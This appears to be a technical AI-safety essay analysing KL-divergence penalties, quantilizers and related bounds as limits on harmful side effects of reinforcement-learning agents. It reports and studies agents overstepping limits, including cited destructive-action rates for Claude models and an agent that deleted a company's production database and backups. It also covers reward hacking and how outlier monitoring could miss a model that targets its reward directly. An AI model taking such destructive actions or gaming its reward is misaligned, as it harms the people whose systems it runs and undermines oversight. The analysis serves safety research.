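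$V_i(s')$ is the most the agent could achieve on goal $i$ from the next state $s'$. The formula compares the expected value of $V_i$ under two distributions of next states. AUP adds up the absolute differences instead of taking the largest, but this is a minor departure because the sum equals the largest difference over all functions made by adding or subtracting the $V_i$.

The resemblance ends after the next state because $V_i$ is an optimal value, calculated as if the agent will pursue goal $i$ as well as possible from then on. AUP does this separately for each goal, and no single policy pursues every goal that well, so AUP does not compare two futures that would really happen. Suppose the agent obtains an administrator's password and never uses it. The files are unaffected, so a metric based on their value gives zero, but AUP penalises the agent for what it could now do. If the agent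 instead moves everyone's files to an archive that only it can open, nobody else can work, but AUP may give a low penalty because the agent could quickly move them back.

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that AUP and the future-task approach both use the agent's own optimal values. It proposes considering the values of other agents, who may have different abilities. The staff would be less able to do their jobs as soon as their files went into the archive.

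### From actions to outcomes

The claim that similar actions have similar effects has a precise version. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of complete runs $\tau$ under the new policy and the reference policy. As before, the environment's replies cancel, and the chain rule leaves only the choices of action:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\tau\,\|\,Q_\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

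Now let $o$ be any outcome that the run determines, such as the files on the server at the end. The probability of a run is the probability of its outcome times the probability of the run given that outcome, so $P(\tau)=P(o)\,P(\tau\mid o)$, and likewise for $Q$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging under $P$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\tau\,\|\,Q_\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(P_o\,\|\,Q_o)+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\tau\mid o)\,\|\,Q(\tau\mid o)\big)\big]$$

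The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_o\,\|\,Q_o)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Discarding information, here everything about the run except its outcome, cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general inequality in the same way. The two sides are equal only if, for each outcome, both policies have the same distribution over the runs that lead to it. *Imitation Learning as $f$-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves a related bound for $f$-divergences that satisfy the triangle inequality, which include total variation but not KL.

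The inequality also covers outcomes long after the run. Later events may involve chance, but given the same run, their probabilities are the same under both policies and so cancel too. This is the best argument for treating a KL penalty as an impact measure, because it avoids the problem of chaotic environments. Even if the agent's movements affect the weather, the probability distributions over weather under the two policies can diverge by no more than the policies' actions do. A KL budget therefore caps something close to the kind of measure Lindner and colleagues suggested for such environments, with the reference policy as the baseline. The developer doesn't have to model the world or choose which variables matter.

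The cap can be very loose, because many changes in action don't change the outcome. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among 100 wordings for its report, whatever it did to the files. The new policy always uses the same wording, and also deletes backups in 7% of runs instead of 1%. The total divergence is about 4.7 nats, but the divergence over the files is only 0.08. A developer who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from changes to the files.

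A change that doesn't affect the distribution of outcomes can still be harmful. In the earlier example, the agent breaks the vase exactly as often as the person would have, so the divergence over the vase's final state is zero. A KL penalty on actions detects this change because it compares the two policies separately in each situation.

A small divergence over outcomes doesn't prove safety either. In the server example, a sevenfold rise in deleted backups produces a divergence of 0.08 nats, and the divergence would be the same if the backups were worthless. To infer a small expected loss from a small divergence, a developer also needs a limit on how bad the outcomes can be.

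Measuring the divergence over actions also has practical advantages. The two models already calculate the probabilities of their actions, but nobody has a formula for the probability of each possible state of a company's files. *On integral probability metrics, $\phi$-divergences and binary classification* (2009) notes that KL divergence is difficult to estimate from samples in high dimensions. AUP is also computationally demanding because it requires an optimal value function for every auxiliary goal.

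Even a tight limit on outcomes is only as good as the reference policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe KL regularisation to a trusted policy as the usual remedy for bad behaviour in reinforcement learning, but argue that it can fail when the reference policy is only a learned prediction of what a trusted policy would do. Impact measures also depend on a safe baseline, as the car example shows, but for many tasks it is easier to establish that doing nothing is safe than that a large language model is. The tests of unmodified office and coding agents found many side effects.

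### Errors and omissions in the reward

KL penalties and impact measures both exist because the proxy reward may be wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) lists impact measures and quantilizers among possible remedies for reward hacking. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of actions. *How conservative should the partial maximisers be* calls this a relative limit on optimisation, while a low-impact AI has an absolute limit on how much it may change the world or other agents' power. A KL penalty is relative in the same sense. If a quantilizer draws its actions from the reference policy, its divergence from that policy is $\ln(1/q)$.

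In RLHF, the KL penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward model. Lambert wants such methods to prevent failures that are visible in the text itself, including repeated text, sudden changes of language and too many special characters. An impact measure guards against harms that the reward leaves out. Turner and colleagues want the agent to preserve its ability to achieve the true reward, even though nobody can specify that reward yet.

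Mathematically, leaving a term out of the reward is one kind of reward error. If the true reward is $r_{\mathrm{task}}+r_{\mathrm{env}}$ and the designer writes down only $r_{\mathrm{task}}$, the proxy reward is wrong by $-r_{\mathrm{env}}$. A KL penalty can correct for this when the reference policy already scores well on $r_{\mathrm{env}}$. For example, a reference policy trained on the work of careful administrators would almost never delete backups, so a KL penalty discourages deletion even if the reward doesn't mention backups.

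The two problems differ when the reference policy often causes the harm that the reward omits. If the reference policy learned from administrators who routinely deleted backups, a KL penalty does little to stop the agent from deleting them, but an impact measure can still penalise the loss. The problems also differ when an error in the reward model has no effect outside the text. A reward model that overvalues length will make the agent pad its reports. A KL penalty limits this padding, but an impact measure that covers only the server's files does not.

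A true improvement can also require a large divergence. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties on divergence in the states that policies visit. Often, no penalty strength ranked a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and a policy that hacked the proxy reward.

If the limit is needed because the reward model is inaccurate, more feedback may allow a developer to relax it. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes an impact penalty that similarly fades as an AI gathers evidence about what people value. But it also proposes using impact measures to build AIs that do limited tasks and are never meant to change the world on a large scale. A more accurate task reward would not remove the reason for limiting the impact of these AIs.

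Participants in online discussions have given another reason to prefer methods that limit optimisation, which also applies to KL penalties. An impact measure is itself a proxy, so an agent that optimises strongly may find harmful actions whose impact the measure underestimates, such as building a second robot to avoid the penalty. A KL penalty limits how strongly the policy can favour any unusual action, including one that exploits a flaw in the reward. However, an agent under such a limit may cause a disaster through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would try to avoid it. If the reference policy is equally likely to free space by deleting backups or by clearing caches, and both earn the same reward, a KL penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer clearing caches.

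## How much harm a KL budget can rule out

If a developer knows the reference policy's probabilities exactly and has found that the policy rarely does harm, a KL budget limits how much harm any policy within the budget can do. This limit is reasonably tight for small, common losses, weak for rare disasters, and nonexistent for some kinds of harm.

### The probability of one event

Let $p$ be the probability that a run of the reference policy ends in some harmful event, such as the loss of every backup, and let $x$ be the same probability under the new policy. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence over this yes-or-no outcome is at most the divergence over complete runs. With a budget of $\kappa$ nats per run, it follows that

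$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}\;\le\;\kappa$$

The largest $x$ that satisfies this is the highest probability the budget allows:

| Probability under the reference policy | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 4.6 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 38% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 25% | 52% |

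A policy can reach these figures by multiplying the probability of every harmful run by $x/p$ and scaling down the probabilities of all other runs by the same factor, which uses none of its divergence budget on anything else. With 0.1 nats, it makes a one-in-a-million event about 12,000 times as likely. The other 98.8% of its runs look exactly like the reference policy's. If the budget applies to each run separately, the event has a 70% chance of happening at least once in 100 runs.

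Making an event certain takes $\ln(1/p)$ nats, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues allowed ten nats for continuations of at most 24 tokens, which is enough to make an event certain if its reference probability is 0.000045, or once in 22,000 runs. To keep a one-in-a-million event below one in a thousand, the budget would have to be 0.0059 nats for the whole run, or about six millionths of a nat per token over a thousand tokens.

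The table also shows that a safer reference policy helps little. Reducing $p$ a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers the limit at 0.1 nats only from 1.2% to 0.7%. This is because the limit depends on the logarithm of $p$, as in the rough version $x\le(\kappa+\ln 2)/\ln(1/p)$. For the same reason, the developer doesn't need to know $p$ precisely. If 10,000 test runs of the reference policy produce no such event, the developer can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.0003, which gives a limit of 2.8% at 0.1 nats.

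All this describes the worst policy within the budget, and nothing in particular steers training toward it. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reward-tilted reference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that if the proxy reward varies by at most $R$ between the worst and best replies, this policy makes no reply more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. In the server example $R$ is 2, so at $\beta=1$ the factor is at most 7.4 and a one-in-a-million event stays below one in 100,000. At $\beta=0.25$ the factor can reach 2,981, which allows the same event a probability of up to 0.3%. This protection depends on a bounded reward and on training that gets close to the optimum.

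### Expected harm

A single event has no size, and a developer may care more about the average loss. Let $h$ be the harm done in a run, in pounds. The identity that gave the best policy under a KL penalty works for any quantity, including harm. If we put $h$ in place of the reward, write $t$ for $1/\beta$ and use the fact that a divergence is never negative, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]\;\le\;\frac{1}{t}\Big(\kappa+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{th}\big]\Big)\qquad\text{for every } t>0$$

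This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves directly in a few lines. The developer can choose the $t$ that gives the lowest limit. If $h$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the best $t$ gives the same limit as the one for a single event. For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 0.1 nats, the best $t$ is about 9.4 and the limit is again 1.2%.

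The inequality becomes simpler if large losses are rare enough under the reference policy. Harm is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, if for some $\sigma$ the logarithm above is at most $t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]+t^2\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$. The increase in expected harm is then at most $\kappa/t+t\sigma^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=\sqrt{2\kappa}/\sigma$:

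$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}$$

*Thompson Sampling for Stochastic Bandits with Noisy Contexts* (2024) derives the bound this way. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, applied it to rewards. The bound helps explain why Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence. The square root is an upper limit for any training algorithm, set by the tails of the reward under the reference policy. The same limit applies to harm. If losses under the reference policy are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £100, a budget of 0.1 nats allows the average loss to rise by at most £45, and 10 nats allow at most £447.

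This formula is easy to misuse because $\sigma$ is not in general the standard deviation. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 million and no other losses. The standard deviation is £1,000, which would give a limit of £447 at 0.1 nats. The true limit is about £11,900, because the budget allows the probability to rise to 1.2%. Setting $\sigma=M/2$ is always safe for a harm between 0 and $M$, but here it gives a limit of £224,000. The formula for a single event works better when the concern is one rare disaster.

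The bound can be extended to tails somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) gives a version for any known limit on the exponential average. For sub-gamma harm with scale $c$, whose tail may fall off only exponentially, the increase is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\kappa}+c\kappa$. Every version requires $e^{th}$ to have a finite average under the reference policy for some positive $t$. This is hard to check, because the rarest and worst runs dominate the average, and a developer who samples the reference policy will seldom see them.

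A developer who knows the proxy reward can also ask what that reward will do, instead of what the worst policy could do. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a formula for the change in any quantity when a policy moves from the reference policy to the reward-tilted reference $\pi^*$. With harm as the quantity, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(h,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

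Harm rises only if, under the reference policy, harmful runs tend to score well on the exponentiated reward. In the server example at $\beta=1$, the formula gives an increase of 6 percentage points in deleted backups, from 1% to 7%. The formula assumes nothing about the tails except that the averages are finite. Developers can estimate the increase from samples of the reference policy before any training, but the estimate is again unreliable for rare harm. If an event has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples will almost certainly contain no example of it, and the estimated increase will be zero.

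Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with $1/\beta$. Averaging several reward models narrows the gap if their errors are independent, but not if they share the same error, for example if they all leave out backups.

### Heavy-tailed harm

If harm $h$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the average of $e^{th}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no limit on average harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, proves that no such limit exists. For any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another with an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like.

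The construction is short. Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of losing more than £$x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1, so that the average loss is £1.50. Now pick a large threshold $T$ and raise the probability of losing more than £$T$ to $10/T$, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold as they were:

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, reference policy | Probability, new policy | Increase in average loss | KL divergence (nats) |
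|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1 in 100 | £15 | 0.15 |
| £1 million | $10^{-18}$ | 1 in 100,000 | £15 | 0.0003 |
| £1 billion | $10^{-27}$ | 1 in 100 million | £15 | 0.0000004 |

The average loss rises by the same amount each time because the losses grow as fast as their probability shrinks. The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which the policy raised it. That logarithm increases slowly when the tail is heavy, so the product falls towards zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm would grow in proportion to $T$ and offset the fall in probability. A policy can also increase the average loss by more. Raising the probability of a loss above £1 trillion to one in a million adds £1.5 million to the average loss, with a divergence of 0.00007 nats.

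The amount a company can lose through one server has a maximum, and a quantity with a maximum is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. A KL budget limits harm that has a maximum, but the limit depends on the largest possible loss, no matter how rarely the reference policy causes losses near that size.

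They extended the result to language models by making every high-reward text more probable by the same factor. They mainly studied the proxy reward $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. If $X$ is heavy-tailed and $V$ is light-tailed, a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and almost no divergence while its true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The catastrophe is that the optimisation achieves nothing. The policy need not do any damage, since the small divergence also prevents a light-tailed true reward from falling far. Damage becomes possible when the true reward can take extremely bad values, as it can for an agent with access to money or infrastructure.

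When $X$ and $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This can fail without independence, even if the error is zero on average at every level of quality. Suppose the error varies widely for middling answers and vanishes for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go to middling answers, and selecting harder for high scores stops improving quality.

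Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal except for the larger model's scores for random strings, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model would rate unusually highly. Llama would almost never write the highest-scoring string they found, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats, but its reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

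This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart did not affect those two models, though a search cannot cover every possible string. Light-tailed scores also don't explain why Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the error in Gao's reward models probably depended on quality, but mention that it might instead have been heavy-tailed. More importantly for side effects, the test covered only the scores that a neural network gives to texts. An agent's effects on bank accounts or computer networks could have quite different tails. Financial returns, for example, are known to be heavy-tailed.

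Online discussion of the result focused on whether error has heavier tails than true value. One participant expected both to be extremely heavy-tailed and about equally so, in which case the theory predicts almost nothing. Another replied that error probably has the heavier tail, because metrics often diverge from what people want and agents that hack their rewards often reach very high scores. Most metrics work only because people notice when a metric fails and correct it. A reward model that is as capable as the policy and constantly receives new data might keep errors smaller than true value.

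Another participant doubted that training could produce such a policy unnoticed. Training would have to sample some of the extreme runs to learn it, and their rewards would stand out. That seems right for present methods, and watching for outliers takes little effort. But this monitoring would fail if a model worked out how its reward was calculated and went straight to an extreme action it had never tried, or if the harm didn't show up in the reward.

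Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes its heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent whose reward is clipped at a loss of a thousand pounds gets the same reward for losing a billion.

### Capping the probability ratio

Limiting the largest probability ratio, instead of the average logarithm, avoids the problem of heavy tails. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed, do this by sampling only from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of what the reference policy would do. Each action in that fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely and the rest disappear, so for any harm $h$ that is never negative,

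$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[h]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]$$

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times the reference policy's. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy therefore has at most a 0.01% chance under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, but a policy limited only by a KL budget of that size could raise the event's probability to 38%. This is possible because a KL budget limits only the average log probability ratio, so the ratio can be huge on runs that are rare under the reference policy, whereas the quantilizer's ratio never exceeds 100.

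The cap also makes quantilizers the best possible choice for anyone who wants this guarantee to hold for every conceivable harm. The harm might be concentrated on any single action, so no action may become more than $1/q$ times as likely. A quantilizer earns the highest proxy reward possible under that rule because it makes the actions with the highest proxy reward $1/q$ times as likely. The cap also applies to actions that are dangerous because of what follows them. If the reference policy almost never builds a second agent to do its work, a quantilizer almost never will either.

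The same bound limits useful novelty, since a brilliant plan that the reference policy would produce once in a million runs has at most a 0.01% chance of being chosen. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the reference policy. If that policy deletes backups in 1% of runs, a 0.01-quantilizer may delete them every time. An imperfectly learned reference policy may assign the wrong probabilities to rare actions.

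In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) identified a further condition, that the part of the true reward the proxy omits must have an upper limit. Suppose the reference policy's trades gain £1 million as often as they lose £1 million, so they do no harm on average. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ might keep only the losing half. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good as well as bad, no guarantee holds unless the agent copies the reference policy exactly.

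Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks with faulty rewards, such as rewarding a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better on the true reward than agents trained to maximise the faulty one, which those agents gamed. The 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied.

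A harder problem is that agents make many decisions. One decision at $q=1/8$ can multiply harm by 8, so two can multiply it by 64. Even if a developer capped the ratio for each token at 1.1, the ratio for a thousand-token run could exceed $10^{41}$. The cap therefore has to apply to complete runs. An agent can't carry out a hundred runs on a live server and keep the best, but it could draft a hundred plans and score those.

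The multiplication is not a problem if harm simply adds up over decisions, because total expected harm then rises by at most a factor of $1/q$. But harm may come from the combination of decisions. In one imagined case, a computer records a trading agent's buy and sell orders as ones and zeros, and later runs them as a program. The reference policy would choose to buy or sell with equal probability at every step, so no single order looks unusual, but the whole sequence could be a dangerous program.

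Best-of-$n$ sampling has nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer. A reply can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ samples, so no reply becomes more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Mroueh proved that, under mild conditions, the divergence from the reference policy is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, or 3.6 for $n=100$. At $n=60{,}000$, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, the bound is about 10 nats. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy would then have less than a 6% chance, compared with 76% under the worst policy at the same divergence.

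The cap need not reduce reward much. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how much reward several methods gained per nat in summarisation and safety training, and compared the results with the theoretical maximum. Best-of-$n$ came close to the maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model) fell well short. However, best-of-$n$ takes more computation because it draws $n$ samples for every answer.

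### Chi-squared divergence

Between an average logarithm and a hard cap lies the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in the ratio:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^{2}\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratios between the two policies, so large ratios increase it sharply. Huang and colleagues use half this quantity. The worst policy within a KL budget of 0.1 nats, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1.2%, has a chi-squared divergence of about 142. KL divergence is never greater than chi-squared divergence, so a limit on chi-squared divergence also limits KL divergence, but not the other way around.

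By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase in expected harm satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h]\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(h)}$$

This bound uses the ordinary variance, which only has to be finite. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed losses, the variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared divergence of 99 lets the average loss rise by at most £8.62, whereas a KL budget allowed an increase of any size. If the probability of losing more than £$x$ were $1/x^{1.5}$, the variance would be infinite and only the cap on the ratio would still limit the increase.

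A 0.01-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of exactly 99. The table takes its value on each measure as a budget:

| Limit on | Budget | One-in-a-million event can reach | Needed for a limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% | finite exponential average |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1.0% | finite variance |
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.01% | finite average |

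The same argument applies to errors in the reward model. A reward model trained on the reference policy's replies has a small average squared error on such replies. Chi-squared divergence limits how large its error can become on the new policy's replies, but KL divergence does so only if the error is light-tailed. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a version of DPO with a chi-squared penalty alongside the KL penalty. At its optimum, no reply is more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference policy, up to a constant factor. With $R=2$ and $\beta=0.25$ that is around 9, compared with 2,981 for the KL penalty alone.

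One of their examples shows what this does when there is little data. The reference policy gives an adequate reply half the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare replies, one excellent and one worthless, 0.5% of the time. There is a 13% chance that neither rare reply appears in 100 comparisons, and training may then favor the worthless one. If it does, at $\beta=0.1$, their formulas give that reply a probability of 60% under ordinary DPO and 3% under the chi-squared version, which gives the adequate reply 93%.

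Chi-squared budgets are harder to use on long texts because one plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies from token to token, whereas KL divergence adds. A chi-squared divergence of 0.01 at each of a thousand independent tokens comes to about 21,000 for the whole text. At that divergence, the upper limit on the probability of an event that is one in a million under the reference policy is 14%. *Correlated Proxies* applies the chi-squared divergence to the states a policy visits instead of its choices at each step.

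## Harmless changes that cost much and harmful changes that cost little

A KL penalty would work well as an impact measure if harmful changes in behaviour usually produced more divergence than harmless ones. The server example shows how easily the opposite can happen. Suppose the reference policy opens its final report with a greeting once in 1,000 runs and deletes backups in 5% of runs. One new policy always opens with a greeting and otherwise behaves as before. Another always deletes the backups. Their divergences from the reference policy are

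$$\ln\frac{1}{0.001}\approx 6.9\ \text{nats (greeting)},\qquad \ln\frac{1}{0.05}\approx 3.0\ \text{nats (deletion)}$$

The greeting changes nothing that matters to the company, yet it adds more than twice as many nats of divergence as deleting every backup. Under a limit of 3.0 nats per run, the agent could delete the backups every time but could greet in only about 53% of runs. A KL penalty also restricts the greeting more than the deletion. If the proxy reward gave 2 extra points for either behavior, the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ would delete backups in 74% of runs and greet in 5%.

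The difference comes from how firmly the reference policy holds each habit. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which is about AI systems that help people make decisions, works out the smallest budget that can reverse a choice between two options. If the reference policy takes the less likely option with probability $p$, making the two equally likely takes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

The required budget is 0.83 nats for deleting backups and 2.76 nats for the greeting. It rises steeply as the reference policy becomes more certain, so a small budget protects habits that the reference policy almost never breaks. It protects weaker habits much less, however harmful breaking them would be.

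A rate of 5% is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude models, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview on a test of destructive actions in production systems. With each model as its own reference policy, making the failure certain would take a divergence of 1.4, 2.5 and 4.8 nats respectively, all less than the greeting. These rates come from a single test and may be much higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

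### Wording, language and format

A harmless change can produce a large divergence if it recurs. Suppose the agent's report has one line for each of 100 files, and on each line the reference policy writes "removed" or "deleted" with equal probability. A policy that always writes "removed" diverges by 0.69 nats per line, or 69 nats in total. A policy could diverge by the same amount by always causing an event that the reference policy causes once in $10^{30}$ runs. But if the reference policy chose a word on the first line and used it throughout, the policy that always writes "removed" would diverge by only 0.69 nats in total, although its reports would be the same.

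Switching the language of a report can cause less divergence than changing one repeated word. If the reference policy writes its report in French once in 1,000 runs, a policy that always writes in French diverges by 6.9 nats, however long the report is. Nearly all of the divergence arises in the opening words, because after a French opening the reference policy would continue in French too.

Divergence also depends on which of several equivalent commands a policy uses. Suppose the reference policy deletes backups with one command in 4.9% of runs and with an equivalent command in 0.1%. A policy that always uses the rarer command diverges by 6.9 nats, of which 3.0 come from deleting the backups and 3.9 from choosing the rarer command. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) makes a related objection to analysing agents token by token. When an agent acts by writing free text,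 the environment has to interpret the text, so it can be better to compare actions at a higher conceptual level.

Studies of real models suggest that fine-tuning changes a good deal of style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared models before and after training to follow instructions. At most positions, both versions ranked the same token first. The changes mainly affected safety disclaimers and discourse markers such as transitional phrases. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on mathematics and other reasoning problems. Supervised fine-tuning shifted many more tokens than GRPO did, and a substantial part of that shift concerned what to say and how to present it. Both studies compared token rankings, which show where the changes fell but not how many nats each one added to the divergence. Some of the changes may also matter, since a missing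 safety disclaimer could mislead someone.

In theory, a KL penalty discourages this waste, because the reward-tilted reference changes the probability of a greeting only if greetings are associated with reward. Real training is less exact, and *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that biases in the training loss and shifts in the data cause a policy to use a considerable part of its KL budget on changes that contribute little to the objective. It proposes a second training stage to get more improvement per nat of KL divergence.

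### The case for penalising every change

The best defence of the KL penalty is that nobody knows in advance which changes matter, so penalising all of them is a reasonable precaution. Adding a greeting looks harmless, but it could break a script that reads the first line of every report. Lindner and colleagues defend impact measures in a similar way, arguing that most environments already suit the people who arranged them. A developer who has spent months refining a reference policy could likewise argue that its behaviour already suits them.

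Lindner and colleagues also distinguish informally between typical actions, such as moving about, which many tasks require, and atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Preventing atypical actions interferes less with normal work. A KL penalty makes a similar distinction without a list of actions, because it restrains only what the reference policy rarely does.

This is a good argument for penalizing the greeting, but a weaker one for penalizing it more than twice as much as deleting backups, since not knowing which changes matter is no reason to think the rarer one is worse. The precaution can also backfire. If the company wants a greeting on every report, the developer has to allow at least 6.9 nats per run. But the developer cannot reserve those nats for greetings, and the same allowance would let the policy do on every run anything that the reference policy does at least once in 1,000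 runs.

### One decisive action

A harmful change can add little divergence from the reference policy because it takes so little text. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that misinterpreted a routine task. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage and significant data loss at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the hosting company's interface allowed a single call to erase a storage volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

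Nobody has published the divergence of that run from any reference policy, but a hypothetical case shows the scale. Suppose an agent has to name the storage volume to erase, and its reference policy names the live volume instead of the test copy in 5% of runs. A policy that always names the live volume diverges from the reference by 3.0 nats. If the whole run has 2,000 tokens, the average is 0.0015 nats per token, about half the largest steering budget that Sadeghi and Becker used. Making the agent write longer explanations would lower the average further without protecting the data.

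Cohen and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where a trained language model played a teacher in a chat. Falling silent added little KL divergence, and the model often gave empty replies. When they lengthened the chat but kept the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 and more frequent with a budget of 20, even though the budget per token was smaller. They therefore advise developers to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token.

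Destructive file operations also tend to add few nats of divergence, because they use ordinary commands that agents need for legitimate work. A reference policy is unlikely to give such commands tiny probabilities. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents harming files or being vulnerable to attacks that would. The harm involved overwriting in 44% of the reports, deletion in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Among the reports that showed whether the files were recoverable, 40% involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. These figures don't show how often agents do such things, because people don't file reports about runs that go well.

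### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested how much a few tokens can matter. It compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model that serves here as the reference policy, with two versions of it trained with verifiable rewards. One version used DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. At each position in these answers, the researchers compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the reference policy's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 0.69 nats.

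The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, the differences were largest near the beginning of an answer and rose slightly again at the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions.

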